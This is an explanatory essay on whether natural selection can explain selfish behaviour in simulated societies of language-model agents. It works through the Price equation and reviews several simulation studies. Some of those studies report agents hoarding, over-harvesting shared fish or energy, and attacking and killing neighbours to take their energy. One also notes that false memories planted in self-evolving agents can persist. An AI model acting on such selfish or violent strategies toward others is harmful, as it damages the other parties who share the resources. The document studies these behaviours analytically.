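# Why selection cannot explain selfishness in agent societies without heritable variation

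## What it means to say that selection made agents selfish

An agent society is a simulated world in which several language-model agents act, interact and usually compete for resources over many steps. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Researchers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with a simulator. The simulator describes a situation in words, the model replies with an action, and the simulator carries out the action and describes the result. Researchers use these worlds to study how groups of models behave when food, energy or money runs short. Some agents hoard, some take advantage of others' restraint, and in a few worlds agents kill their neighbours to take their resources.

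"Selection" has an exact meaning in biology, and several unrelated processes can also leave a simulated world full of selfish agents. That resources were scarce and ruthless agents did well in a run like that does not by itself show that competition selected for selfishness. Distinguishing these processes requires some vocabulary, beginning with terms for the agents themselves.

### The parts of an agent

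Four things determine what an agent does at each step. Training sets the *weights*, the model's learned numbers, and they stay the same during an ordinary simulation. The *system prompt* is the standing text that describes the agent's role and the rules of its world. *Within-run memory* is whatever the agent has recorded, or other agents have told it, since the run began. The simulator adds this memory to the context, the text the model reads at each step. The fourth is chance. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the program usually draws one at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how strongly the draw favors the most likely options. Two agents with the same weights, prompt and memory can therefore act differently.

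Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, describe a set-up in which all four parts are easy to see. Their agents live on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving uses energy, food restores it, and an agent that runs out dies. Every agent reads the same system prompt, which lists the possible actions (including reproducing, sharing energy, and killing a neighbour to take its energy) and gives no instruction to survive. At each step the simulator adds the agent's energy level, what it can see, messages from nearby agents, and the agent's own notes from the last three steps. The sampling temperature is 0.7.

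In one experiment on this grid, every agent ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, from the same prompt. Most reproduced about as soon as they had the 150 units of energy that reproduction uses, while a substantial minority first built up much larger reserves. So two agents can behave differently even when they have the same weights and prompt. The weights and prompt do fix a *disposition*, which is how a model with that prompt tends to behave in a given situation before anything has happened in the run.

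### Five agents and a lake

Many societies are simpler than that grid. In one example, five agents fish from a shared lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month, the remaining fish double in number, up to that limit. Every month each agent privately chooses a catch, the simulator carries out all five catches and announces who took what, and then the agents talk. If they take 50 tons in total, the other 50 grow back to 100, and they can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If they take 60 tons a month, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third, which is too little for another catch of 60.

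These are the rules of the fishery in GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced and several later projects extend. All five agents run on the same model and receive identical instructions, which do not nudge them towards either greed or cooperation.

Agents in GovSim cannot die, even if the lake collapses. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds a cost of living to a similar lake. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, and one that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings is permanently removed from the run. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents live on a grid with food, have limited lifespans and can reproduce. They also write texts that remain in the world after the agents who wrote them die.

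### Selfishness as behaviour

Biologists classify a social behaviour by its effect on the actor and the recipient. *War and peace*, a review of social interactions in infections, gives the usual four categories. Both gain in mutual benefit, and both lose in spite. In altruism the actor loses and the recipient gains, while in selfishness the actor gains and the recipient loses. Biologists measure these gains and losses in lifetime reproductive success. In an agent society they have to be measured in something the simulator logs, such as energy or tons of fish. Selfishness then means benefiting oneself while making others worse off, which includes attacks, over-harvesting and refusals to share.

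The definition does not depend on motive. One of Masumori and Ikegami's agents sent its target the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The attack is selfish because the attacker takes energy and the other agent dies, and it would be just as selfish without the message.

Working out who gained can take some care. *How to make an inclusive-fitness model*, a guide for theoretical biologists, warns that a formula may misclassify a behaviour unless one looks at its net effects on individuals. The same applies to agents fishing from a shared lake. They can empty it because they misjudge how fast the stock regrows. Five agents that each take 12 tons deplete the stock as fast as four that each take 10 and one that takes 20, but only in the second case does one agent get more than the rest. Piatti and colleagues attributed most of the collapses among their 2024 models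 to this kind of miscalculation, a failure to work out how a large catch affects the group in the long run.

### Lewontin's three conditions

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's theory of natural selection to three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ (variation), their differences must go with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in whatever affects survival and reproduction (heredity). Lewontin states heredity as a correlation between parents and offspring in how much each contributes to future generations. While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. The Price equation, a formula for the change in a trait's average between generations, expresses the same requirements algebraically.

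The medium ground finch of Daphne Major, a tiny island in the Galápagos, meets all three conditions. Some birds have deeper, stouter beaks than others. This matters in a drought because the birds soon finish the small, soft seeds, and only those with stout beaks can crack the large, hard ones that remain (Bell 2015, *Every inch a finch*). Chicks also resemble their parents in beak depth. A drought struck in 1976–77, and by 1978 the average beak on the island was deeper, according to *Fluctuating selection*, a review of selection in changing environments. Heavy rain in 1983 brought back the small seeds, and within a few years beaks had returned to roughly their earlier size.

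Natural selection does not require genes, or even life. Lewontin notes that the correlation between parent and offspring could just as well come from culture, and describes test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied RNA molecules with occasional mistakes. The original RNA and a resistant mutant both doubled in one minute, but when the experimenters added a chemical that hinders copying, the original took 4.1 minutes and the mutant 2.0. The mutant's copies were also resistant because it served as their template. By the same reasoning, a prompt that one agent passes to another could transmit heritable traits.

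Competition for scarce resources is not one of the three conditions either. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and selection still occurs if one divides faster than the other. A food shortage in a simulated world therefore doesn't show that any of them holds, even if the agents fight fiercely over food.

### Six explanations for a selfish society

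Suppose that by the tenth month most of the agents at a lake take all the fish they can. There are at least six possible explanations.

The first explanation to consider is that the agents were selfish from the start. In their harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side, each with little energy, in a world without food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and shared its energy in 83.3%. These percentages look like five trials out of six, so the decimals mean little, but five out of six against none is a large difference between models with no shared history. Prompts matter as well. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%, and in the fishery that Rehm built, one sentence of framing could move agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Masumori and Ikegami trace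 the survival behaviour to training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. Selection could still have acted earlier, on the models themselves, and Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between AI developers will favour selfish systems, but that would explain where the agents' initial disposition came from.

An agent's behavior can change with its circumstances while its disposition stays the same. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model draw electricity from a shared reserve, and varied only how fast the reserve refilled. In all three model families tested, the copies preserved the reserve when demand stayed within its peak rate of renewal and overdrew it when demand exceeded that rate, even though the agents were the same. Some of this looks more like short-sightedness than selfishness, because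 overdrawing also harmed the agents, who needed the reserve later. The researchers calculated that even self-interested users would have preserved it if they gave enough weight to the future. If agents sharing a shrinking lake reacted this way, their grabbing would rise steadily.

Memory can produce a similar rise without any change in the food supply. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model play games of cooperation with each other for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the players could see. A longer history lowered cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6% of the time when it could see eighty.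 When the experimenters kept the prompt equally long but replaced the real record with an invented one full of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned. The content of the record was lowering cooperation, and the weights never changed. In *TerraLingua*, the texts that agents leave behind can also influence agents that arrive later.

Imitation can be a form of selection. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by a choice of model and a selfish or collective attitude. Between rounds of games, each user compared earnings with a random peer and copied the peer's choice with a probability that grew with the gap in their earnings. When the games had many players, selfish assistants came to dominate and everyone did badly. This process satisfies Lewontin's conditions, with cultural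 rather than genetic inheritance. But selfishness spread because users switched to assistants that were already selfish, not because any assistant became more selfish.

Imitation between agents within a run is selection only in a looser sense. An agent sees a raid succeed and raids too, but unless something else preserves the habit, it lasts only as long as the record of the raid stays in memory. Agents can also influence each other towards restraint. Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer, instructed to maximise its own profit, to groups that had already had three months to settle on a way of sharing. In one run it began with large catches, then cut them after talking with the others. Overall, though, adding the newcomer reduced the share of runs in which the resource lasted all twelve months from 53.3% to 33.3%.

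The fifth explanation requires only deaths. If two agents hoard, three share, and the three sharers starve, the proportion of hoarders rises from 40% to 100%, although no agent has changed its behavior or been copied. This is *survivor sorting*, a change in a group's average because some of its original members died. In *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection* (1986), Elisabeth Vrba and Stephen Jay Gould drew the wider distinction between sorting, a simple description of which individuals succeed, and selection, one causal process that can produce sorting. Rehm's fishery, which loses agents to poverty and has no births, could show survivor sorting at most.

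Selection in the strict sense requires new agents to inherit from old ones something that varies and affects how many copies an agent leaves. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes such a society, in which each new agent inherits a mutated version of an existing agent's prompt. Under one set of market conditions, the whole final population descended from a single founder in 8 of 10 runs, compared with none of 10 in a neutral control. The researchers tracked the agents' accuracy and how much text they used, so the result illustrates the mechanism of selection but is not evidence about selfishness.

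### Why it matters which one is right

A team that blames selection will rewrite the rules about which agents the simulator copies. If a line in the system prompt actually caused the selfishness, the next run will be as selfish as the last. The explanations also lead to different predictions about long deployments, which matters to anyone extrapolating from a short simulation. Selection is the most worrying explanation here, because a population that keeps producing new inherited variants can end up more selfish than any of its founders, which cannot happen through survivor sorting.

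| Explanation | What would change the behaviour | What to expect from a longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | A different model or system prompt | The same level throughout, if conditions stay the same |
| Reaction to scarcity | More food, or rules that protect it | Selfishness that rises and falls with the supply |
| Within-run memory | Clearing, shortening or rewriting the record | A possible build-up as the record grows, which a reset removes |
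| Imitation within the run | Limits on what agents learn of one another's gains | Spread through the group, then a plateau |
| Survivor sorting | Fewer deaths | A rise that can go no further than the most selfish original members |
| Selection | New rules for who leaves copies and what the copies inherit | Change that can continue over generations |

The rows can combine. In a world with no births, a disposition to attack when hungry may cause the first raid, the victims' memory of that raid may cause the second, and starvation may then remove the agents that did not attack.

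## Why success changes nothing if nothing is inherited

Of Lewontin's three conditions, heredity is the easiest to overlook in a simulated world. It is easy to see from the logs that agents behave differently and that some do better, but harder to see whether anything about the successful agents passes to later ones. If nothing does, their success doesn't change the next generation. A little algebra makes this exact and shows where the argument stops applying, which is sooner than the slogan "no inheritance, no selection" suggests.

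### The Price equation

In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) showed how to split the change in a population's average into two parts. He did this for gene frequencies, but the same split works for any trait that can be given a number.

An agent's score z is 1 if it behaves selfishly and 0 otherwise, so the average score z̄ is the share of selfish agents. Let w be the number of newcomers that count as an agent's offspring, and w̄ the average of w. Let z′ be the average score of an agent's offspring, and Δz = z′ − z the difference between that average and the agent's own score.

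An agent with w offspring adds w × z′ to the next generation's total score. Dividing that total by the number of newcomers gives the new average:

z̄′ = E(wz′)/w̄

Here E means the average over the old agents. Because z′ = z + Δz, the right-hand side splits into E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, gives the change. The quantity E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when agents with high scores tend to leave more offspring, so the result is:

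Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance part "selection" and the remainder "transmission". The transmission term is the average difference between offspring and parent, with each parent counted once for every offspring it leaves. The name is a little misleading because, as Frank (2012) points out in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, the term covers everything the covariance leaves out, including copying errors, a new source of food or a lightning strike.

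The equation follows from the definitions alone, so no experiment could refute it. Critics have therefore called it empty, comparing it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game does need to know that goals decide it. The equation cannot predict whether a given society will turn selfish, but any rise in average selfishness must appear in at least one of its two terms. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists the data needed to calculate those terms: the old population, the new population, a trait value for every member of both, and a record of which old member each new one came from. They cannot be calculated for a simulation that does not record parentage.

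### Ten agents and their offspring

A population has ten agents, five of them selfish, so the selfish share, z̄, is 0.50. Each selfish agent leaves three offspring and each of the others leaves one, so the average number of offspring, w̄, is 2. The twenty offspring then replace their parents.

The average of w × z over the ten agents is (5 × 3 × 1 + 5 × 1 × 0)/10 = 1.5, and w̄ × z̄ is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The covariance is therefore 0.5, and dividing it by w̄ gives a selection term of +0.25.

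Suppose that the agents behave differently because their prompts differ, and that the simulator gives each newcomer an exact copy of its parent's prompt. Offspring then match their parents, so Δz is 0 for every agent and the transmission term is 0. The average rises by 0.25, to 0.75. Counting gives the same average, since fifteen of the twenty newcomers are selfish.

Now suppose instead that all ten agents run on the same weights and the same prompt, and that an agent with this prompt turns out selfish half the time. Chance differences in sampling or starting position determine which ones do. The five selfish agents still leave three offspring each, but those offspring have the same prompt and also turn out selfish only half the time. On average they score 0.5, which is 0.5 below their parents, while the offspring of the other five score 0.5 above theirs. Weighting each parent by its number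 of offspring gives (5 × 3 × (−0.5) + 5 × 1 × 0.5)/10 = −0.5, and dividing by w̄ gives −0.25. The two terms cancel, and the average stays at 0.50. Twenty newcomers will seldom split exactly ten and ten, so 0.50 is the average to expect over many runs.

The simulator copies prompts perfectly in both worlds, but in the second world the prompts are all the same, so it doesn't matter whose copy a newcomer gets. Selection therefore needs heritable variation, not just copying. With different prompts, the selfish share rises from 0.50 to 0.75, then 0.90, then 0.96 over successive generations. With a shared prompt and the same payoffs, selfish agents still win every round, but each new generation starts at 0.50.

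It may seem odd that the selection term is still +0.25 in a world where winning has no effect on the next generation. Frank gives another way to divide the same total:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz)

Here the covariance is between an agent's success and the scores of its *offspring*. In the shared-prompt world, every agent's offspring average 0.5, so the covariance is zero, and so is the average of Δz. With exact copies, z′ equals z, so the covariance is +0.25 as before.

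The choice between the two forms matters when the environment changes. Suppose food runs short just as the newcomers arrive, and the shared prompt now produces selfish behaviour 80% of the time. The average rises from 0.50 to 0.80. In the usual form, +0.25 of the rise is attributed to selection and +0.05 to transmission, although the newcomers would have behaved the same way whoever their parents were. In Frank's alternative, none of the rise is attributed to success and all +0.30 to the change in behaviour. *Potential for evolutionary responses to climate change*, a review of tree populations, similarly notes that if a population has no genetic variation, any change in its traits in a new environment must come from plasticity, meaning that the same genes produce a different tree.

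Frank does not consider the alternative form better in general. Its E(Δz) term counts every agent equally, including those that leave no offspring. If starving agents would have passed on badly garbled prompts but none reproduced, E(Δz) would include a large effect that never reached the next generation. But for a society suspected of having no inheritance, the alternative form is more direct, because it measures whether the offspring of successful agents differ from the offspring of the rest.

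Some newcomers have no parent, because the simulator creates them from a standard prompt to keep the population up. Frank describes an extension of the equation, due to Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith, that covers them. If a fraction p of the new generation has no parent, the total change is 1 − p times the ordinary change, plus p times the difference between the parentless newcomers' average and the old average. In the world with exact copies, if half of the next generation came from parents and half from a standard prompt that yields selfishness 50% of the time, the average would rise by 0.125 instead of 0.25. If every newcomer came from the standard prompt, it would not rise.

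### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders use a shorter formula for the same problem:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average trait value of the parents, weighted by how many offspring each leaves, minus the average of the whole population. For the ten agents it is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. The response to selection, R, is the resulting change in the next generation. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the difference between parents that reappears between their offspring. Frank derives the formula from the Price equation by splitting each individual's trait into a part that it transmits and a part that it does not, and assuming that nothing else changes during transmission. In the shared-prompt world, every agent transmits the same 50% tendency to be selfish, but not the luck that made it selfish or unselfish.

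Copying can also be partly faithful. Suppose a newcomer gets its parent's prompt 40% of the time, and otherwise gets one at random from a stock in which half the prompts are selfish. Then 70% of selfish parents' offspring are selfish, compared with 30% of unselfish parents' offspring. The difference between these rates gives an h² of 0.4.

| How newcomers get their behaviour | h² | Selection term | Transmission term | New average |
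|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the parent's prompt | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Parent's prompt 40% of the time, otherwise a random one | 0.4 | +0.25 | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| One prompt for everyone | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

In all three rows, selfish agents out-reproduce the rest three to one, so an observer who recorded only reproductive success could not tell the rows apart.

The formula covers one generation at a time. If the partly faithful copying continues, the share of selfish agents rises from 0.60 and levels off at about 0.64, because the random prompts pull it back towards a half. According to *Using genomic prediction to detect microevolutionary change of a quantitative trait*, the breeder's equation usually predicts the response well in breeding programmes and experiments, but much less well in the wild. One reason is that a change in the environment can hide a response. In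 an agent society, the inherited prompts might grow greedier over the generations while food became more plentiful, and the attack rate might stay flat. So neither a flat average nor a rising one is enough to show whether selection occurred.

### When deaths alone shift the average

So far every generation has consisted entirely of newcomers. Things change if the agents that did well are still there at the end.

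In a society of twenty agents, ten have a selfish prompt and ten do not. A famine kills two of the selfish agents and six of the others, leaving eight and four. The selfish share has risen from 0.50 to 0.67, although no agent was copied. The Price equation describes this change if fitness w is 1 for an agent that survives and 0 for one that dies. Mean fitness w̄ is then 0.6, the covariance between fitness and selfishness is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the selection term is 0.1/0.6, or about +0.17. The transmission term is zero because survivors keep their prompts. Price had a similar case in mind from the start. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and the course does not change anyone's IQ, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between those who enter and those who finish.

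The same thing happens to rocks. *From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat, 2013) repeats an example from the biologist Leigh Van Valen. Granite consists mostly of feldspar and quartz. Weather turns the feldspar to clay but does little to the quartz, so most beaches end up as sand that resists weathering better than the granite did, even though no grain of quartz became tougher or had offspring.

Survivor sorting like this can raise selfishness only up to a limit. If the famine returns and again kills 20% of the selfish agents and 60% of the others, the selfish share should rise to about 0.80 and then 0.89, while the population shrinks from twelve to eight to about six. Once the last unselfish agent is dead, further deaths cannot raise the average, and no agent will be greedier than the greediest founder unless the survivors themselves change.

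Sorting also requires survivors to keep their traits. Price's example has the same condition, since a course that changed people's IQs would require the full equation. If all twenty agents shared one prompt, and whether each behaved selfishly were determined anew every month, the eight selfish survivors would be selfish only half the time the month after the famine, and the average would fall back to 0.50. Deaths can sort agents that share a prompt only if something durable, such as a habit recorded in an agent's notes, keeps their behavior different.

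Sorting has a lasting effect when new agents replace the dead. Suppose that each agent's behaviour is set for life when it arrives, with an even chance of being selfish, that 80% of selfish agents and 40% of the others survive each round, and that new agents fill the gaps. The selfish share climbs from 0.50 to 0.75 and stays there, because selfish agents live three times as long on average. Success therefore changes the makeup of the population without inheritance, but the change stops at 0.75, and half of all newcomers are still selfish. Comparing newcomers from early and late in a run would reveal that nothing is inherited, which comparing the whole population would not.

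Bourrat's simulations show the same limit on a larger scale. Each began with about 5,000 individuals, each with a fixed chance of surviving a time step, picked at random between 0 and 0.99. With no births, the population died out. In another version, a few individuals could have offspring and pass on the ability to have them, but every newborn got a random survival rate. The population recovered, and deaths alone raised the share of individuals with the highest survival rate to about 5%, where it stayed. When offspring instead inherited their parent's survival rate exactly, that type quickly took over.

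### Whether to call it selection

One could object that this argument defines "selection" too narrowly. Evolutionary biologists who measure selection in the wild often do so within a single generation, by recording which individuals survive or breed. Svensson (2023) opens a review of forty years of such work with a 1983 passage by Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, who held that natural selection acts on traits whatever their genetic basis, and that one can measure its immediate effects without knowing anything about heredity. The evolutionary *response* to selection, however, does depend on genetic variation. In their terms, every row of the table above shows selection for selfishness, with S at 0.25, but the bottom row shows no response.

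So "competition selected for selfish agents" can be true of a society in which every agent shares a prompt. But it would be false to say that competition made the agents selfish or that later generations will be more selfish, which are claims about R, the response to selection. Anyone who uses "selected" in Lande and Arnold's sense should say so, because most readers will assume it implies a response.

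Even a real S does not show that selfishness was what paid. Vrba and Gould, in *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection*, warned against treating sorting as if it were selection because organisms are not the only things that selection acts on, and genes and whole species can differ in success too. Sorting at one level can then be a by-product of something at another. Plain accident can have the same effect in a simulator. Suppose that five of the ten agents start next to the food, that agents there leave three offspring and agents elsewhere leave one, and that four of the lucky five happen to be selfish, against one of the rest. The selection term for selfishness comes to +0.15, although being selfish won nobody any food. Frank describes a method for taking such cases apart. One predicts w from both z and a second variable y, in this case a starting place beside the food, and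 writes

w̄Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Cov(y, z)

where β₁ is the effect of selfishness with location held constant, β₂ is the effect of location with selfishness held constant, and the transmission term is left out. In this example β₁ is 0 and β₂ is 2, and Cov(y, z) is 0.15, so location accounts for the whole of the change. Exact copying would still lift the selfish share from 0.50 to 0.65. The method only works, of course, for variables that somebody thought to record.

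Some authors take the more radical view that natural selection needs no reproduction. *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) discusses the work of W. Ford Doolittle, who wants to make the Gaia hypothesis respectable among Darwinians. The hypothesis holds that the Earth's living things and their surroundings form one system that keeps itself habitable. There is only one Earth and it has no offspring, so Doolittle relies on selection by survival, in which things come to predominate because they last. Bourrat, in *A Pricean formalization of Gaia*, uses the Price equation to argue that Gaia can fit within Darwinism, provided that some process at a lower level, such as that of an ecosystem, can contribute.

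Doolittle's persisting systems also change over time, and those that last longest are the most likely to have picked up changes that help them last. An agent that rewrites its own standing instructions during a run is in the same position. Deaths could then leave a group more selfish than any founder was at the start, even with no births. Bourrat grants that survivors could in principle build up complicated traits this way, but adds that one individual would almost never hit on several helpful changes in a row. That holds for random changes, but a language model's edits to its own notes are hardly random, so the odds could be better for agents. The traits would then come more from the editing than from the deaths.

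Charbonneau (2014) argues in *Populations without Reproduction* that, to evolve by natural selection, a population needs new members to replace the ones it loses and "memory", meaning that a change in the mix of types carries over to the next generation. Parents and offspring are one way to get both, but Charbonneau argues that there are others. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, describe a thought experiment of Charbonneau's that will be familiar to people who run agent societies. A researcher synthesises bacteria that cannot reproduce, exposes them to a poison, records the survivors of each type in a spreadsheet, and synthesises a new batch in the same proportions. After enough rounds, the most resistant type dominates even though none of the bacteria reproduced.

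Zhang and Li do not accept this as a full case of evolution by natural selection. They argue that the batches have no biological link to one another and that the researcher does all the work, so crediting the population for evolving is like praising a swimmer whose every movement is controlled by people under the water. They limit this argument to biology and leave culture open. The objection loses much of its force with agents, which ordinarily do not copy themselves. A simulator written by people copies their prompts for them. If a researcher counts eight selfish survivors and four others, then gives two-thirds of the agents in the next run the selfish prompt, the researcher has passed on the trait as parents would. It seems sensible to count this as inheritance and to check for it.

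Both sides require something to carry the difference forward. Charbonneau drops the requirement for parents but still requires memory, and a society that restarts every agent from one fixed prompt has no memory of who won. A shared noticeboard might provide that memory. If agents leave texts behind, as they do in *TerraLingua*, and long-lived raiders write more of them, newcomers with identical prompts could read mostly raiders' advice. The raiders' success would then affect the next generation even though no newcomer descended from any particular raider.

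Godfrey-Smith handles such cases by treating being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Zhang and Li report that he separates paradigm Darwinian populations, which can build up complex adaptations, from marginal ones, which meet the conditions only in part. A related distinction is between distribution explanations, which account for how common the existing types are, and origin explanations, which account for how a new type came about. Deaths among mixed founders can explain why most of the agents left at the lake are greedy, but not where a new and more ruthless strategy came from. For selection to help explain that, successful variants have to multiply, so that there are more copies in which the next useful change can occur.

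### Whether selection explains any one agent

Suppose that selection has worked properly, with different prompts copied exactly, and that fifteen of the twenty newcomers are selfish. Selection explains why there are fifteen selfish newcomers, but does it also explain why one of them, agent 14, is selfish?

*What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson, 2013) describes the philosopher Elliott Sober's position that selection cannot, even in principle, explain why an individual has the traits it has, as opposed to that same individual having different ones. On this view, agent 14 is selfish because it received its parent's prompt. Unselfish agents left fewer offspring, which explains why agent 14 has so few unselfish neighbours but not why agent 14 itself is selfish.

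Karen Neander replied that selection is cumulative. When a prompt succeeds early, it is copied, and each extra copy is another place where a further change can occur. A prompt that combines several such changes might never have existed if the earlier versions had not spread, and then past selection is part of the reason agent 14 has it. *The Negative View of Natural Selection* also argues that selection can help explain why an individual has its traits, using a general account of when a cause is relevant to an explanation.

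Some of the disagreement is about what makes an individual the one it is. If agent 14 is by definition the offspring of a particular parent, with a particular selfish prompt, then it could not have been kind, and Sober's contrast leaves selection nothing to explain. If "agent 14" instead names a slot in the simulator that some newcomer was going to fill anyway, selection among the parents does affect which prompt went into it. Agents, unlike real organisms, could often have numbered slots, so for them the answer depends partly on what we choose the label to refer to.

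Whether Neander or Sober is right, when one agent attacks another, the first causes to look into are the attacker's prompt, hunger and memories. Neander's argument lets selection help explain the prompt only where prompts vary, are inherited and accumulate changes. If every agent reads the same fixed prompt, her argument does not apply, and Sober's conclusion holds for that society even if Neander is right in general.

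### What is left of the claim

Without heritable variation, selection cannot make one generation of newcomers more selfish than the last. It can still increase the share of selfish agents in a society if agents differ in lasting ways and the less selfish ones die sooner. The share stops rising when the remaining agents no longer differ or when deaths and replacements balance. Unless agents also modify themselves, selection produces no behaviour that some founder or newcomer did not already have.

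Someone has to establish for each society that it lacks heritable variation, and reading the system prompt may not be enough. A difference between agents can be passed on through a copied prompt, through the researcher's tally of which types survived, or through text that remains after its author is gone. Any of these would make selection a possible explanation for selfishness again.

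## Check what is copied, what varies and who leaves more copies

Whether selection could have acted in a given society depends mostly on how the simulator works. A paper's methods section, prompt appendix and code usually describe this, so it helps to read them before looking at any graph of rising greed. Six questions cover what to check.

### Do the agents differ at the start, and in what?

Agents can begin a run with different weights, different prompts or personas, different abilities assigned by the simulator, or just luckier starting positions. The experimental setup normally names the model, and the prompt template shows which fields change from agent to agent. A reader needs both, because words like "identical" and "homogeneous" often describe only one part of an agent. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, run for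 15 days, and calls four of them homogeneous because all ten agents in each ran on the same model. The agents still had different roles in their system prompts, such as conflict mediator or risk researcher.

In *TerraLingua*, every agent gets the same system prompt. At every step, the simulator also sends each agent a second message containing its personality scores, so a reader who checked only the system prompt would wrongly conclude that the instructions never vary.

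In some societies the agents start out the same. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) describes agents that decide whether to visit a bar that may be too crowded to enjoy. They all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o and start without memories, so any individuality comes from what happens to them later. Selection could still act in such a society if copying introduced differences, but exact copying does not. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that multiplies by duplicating its own weight file replicates perfectly and therefore cannot evolve.

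### Does the simulator remove agents and add new ones?

Copying agents, varying them and removing them are separate operations in a simulator's code, and many simulators only remove them. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulates five agents, each running on a different small model. Agents spend energy on every piece of text they generate and earn it back by answering exam questions. An agent that runs out shuts down, though a donation from another agent can restart it. No new agents are added, yet a footnote describes the shutdowns as "mirroring selection under resource scarcity". When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run, while the larger ones used energy faster. This is survivor sorting, because the models that last longer don't leave any copies.

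A simulator that can add agents may never do so. In *Emergence World*, agents die when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them, and they can create a new agent by passing a proposal. In the town with a mixture of models, they passed a proposal to create an agent called Lux. The town hall's records marked the proposal as implemented and two residents published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared on the list of characters. None of the five towns gained an agent. Counting arrivals in the log shows whether a simulator actually added any agents.

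In *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, Angelo (2026) wrote for the business magazine Fortune about the town that ran on the model Grok 4.1 Fast. According to the headline, Grok "went extinct" within four days. Ten agents died, but the model was unaffected, and a new town could start with ten more agents exactly like them.

### Does a newcomer receive anything from a particular parent?

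The function that creates new agents during a run determines what they inherit. If it takes only a name, a position and some starting energy, a new agent inherits nothing that could make it selfish. Searching the code for "inherit" can mislead, because programmers also use the word when one class of object reuses another's code.

Family terms in a prompt don't show that agents inherit different traits, either. In Masumori and Ikegami's grid world, agents reproduce but have no genes. Each agent's prompt names its parent and lists its descendants, but its instructions are the same as everyone else's. Masumori and Ikegami call the world "Sugarscape-style", after a simulation that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* that the original Sugarscape included sexual reproduction and genetic inheritance.

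Memory is the channel readers are most likely to overlook. The simulator may start a new agent with an empty memory or with a copy of its parent's. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this copying Lamarckian, after the idea that parents pass on what they acquire during their lives, and warns that false memories planted in one generation can persist into later ones. In such a society, a parent's record of successful raids could make its offspring more likely to raid, even though every agent has the same prompt and weights.

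### Does the inherited thing affect selfish behaviour?

An inherited trait can influence an agent's choices if it is in the model's input or if it changes what an action achieves. Either effect may be small, even if the trait is called a "genome" or a "personality". The best evidence that a trait matters is a test of behaviour.

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the trait their agents inherit affects how they behave. The agents live in a simulated band of hunter-gatherers, where they can collect plants, hunt together, share, rob and fight. The prompt gives each agent one of four moral types: selfish, concerned only with kin, kind to those who are kind in return, or kind to everybody. Offspring get exactly their parent's type. The researchers had another model, GPT-5, guess each agent's type from its actions, and it was right about 89% of the time. Two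 rewrites of the prompt changed that figure by no more than three percentage points. The inherited type therefore does shape behaviour in this society.

### Does the number of copies depend on it?

To check who leaves more copies, a reader needs the rule that decides which agents become parents. The simulator may pick the richest agents, let any agent reproduce once it has enough energy, or choose at random. Phrases such as "selection pressure" and "survival pressure" don't reliably show what the rule is, because authors often use them for scarcity in general.

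In the hunter-gatherer simulation, agents reproduce once they are old and healthy enough. Each run began with two agents of each type, and the researchers checked which types still had living members at step 80. The selfish type survived in 4 of 20 runs and the universally kind type in 12. Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. But the result follows partly from how they defined selfish agents, which have offspring and then give them no care. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from a parent. This can still be selection, but against one particular way of being selfish. An agent that robbed its neighbours to feed its children might do much better. With only two founders of each type, a couple of unlucky hunts could also end a lineage.

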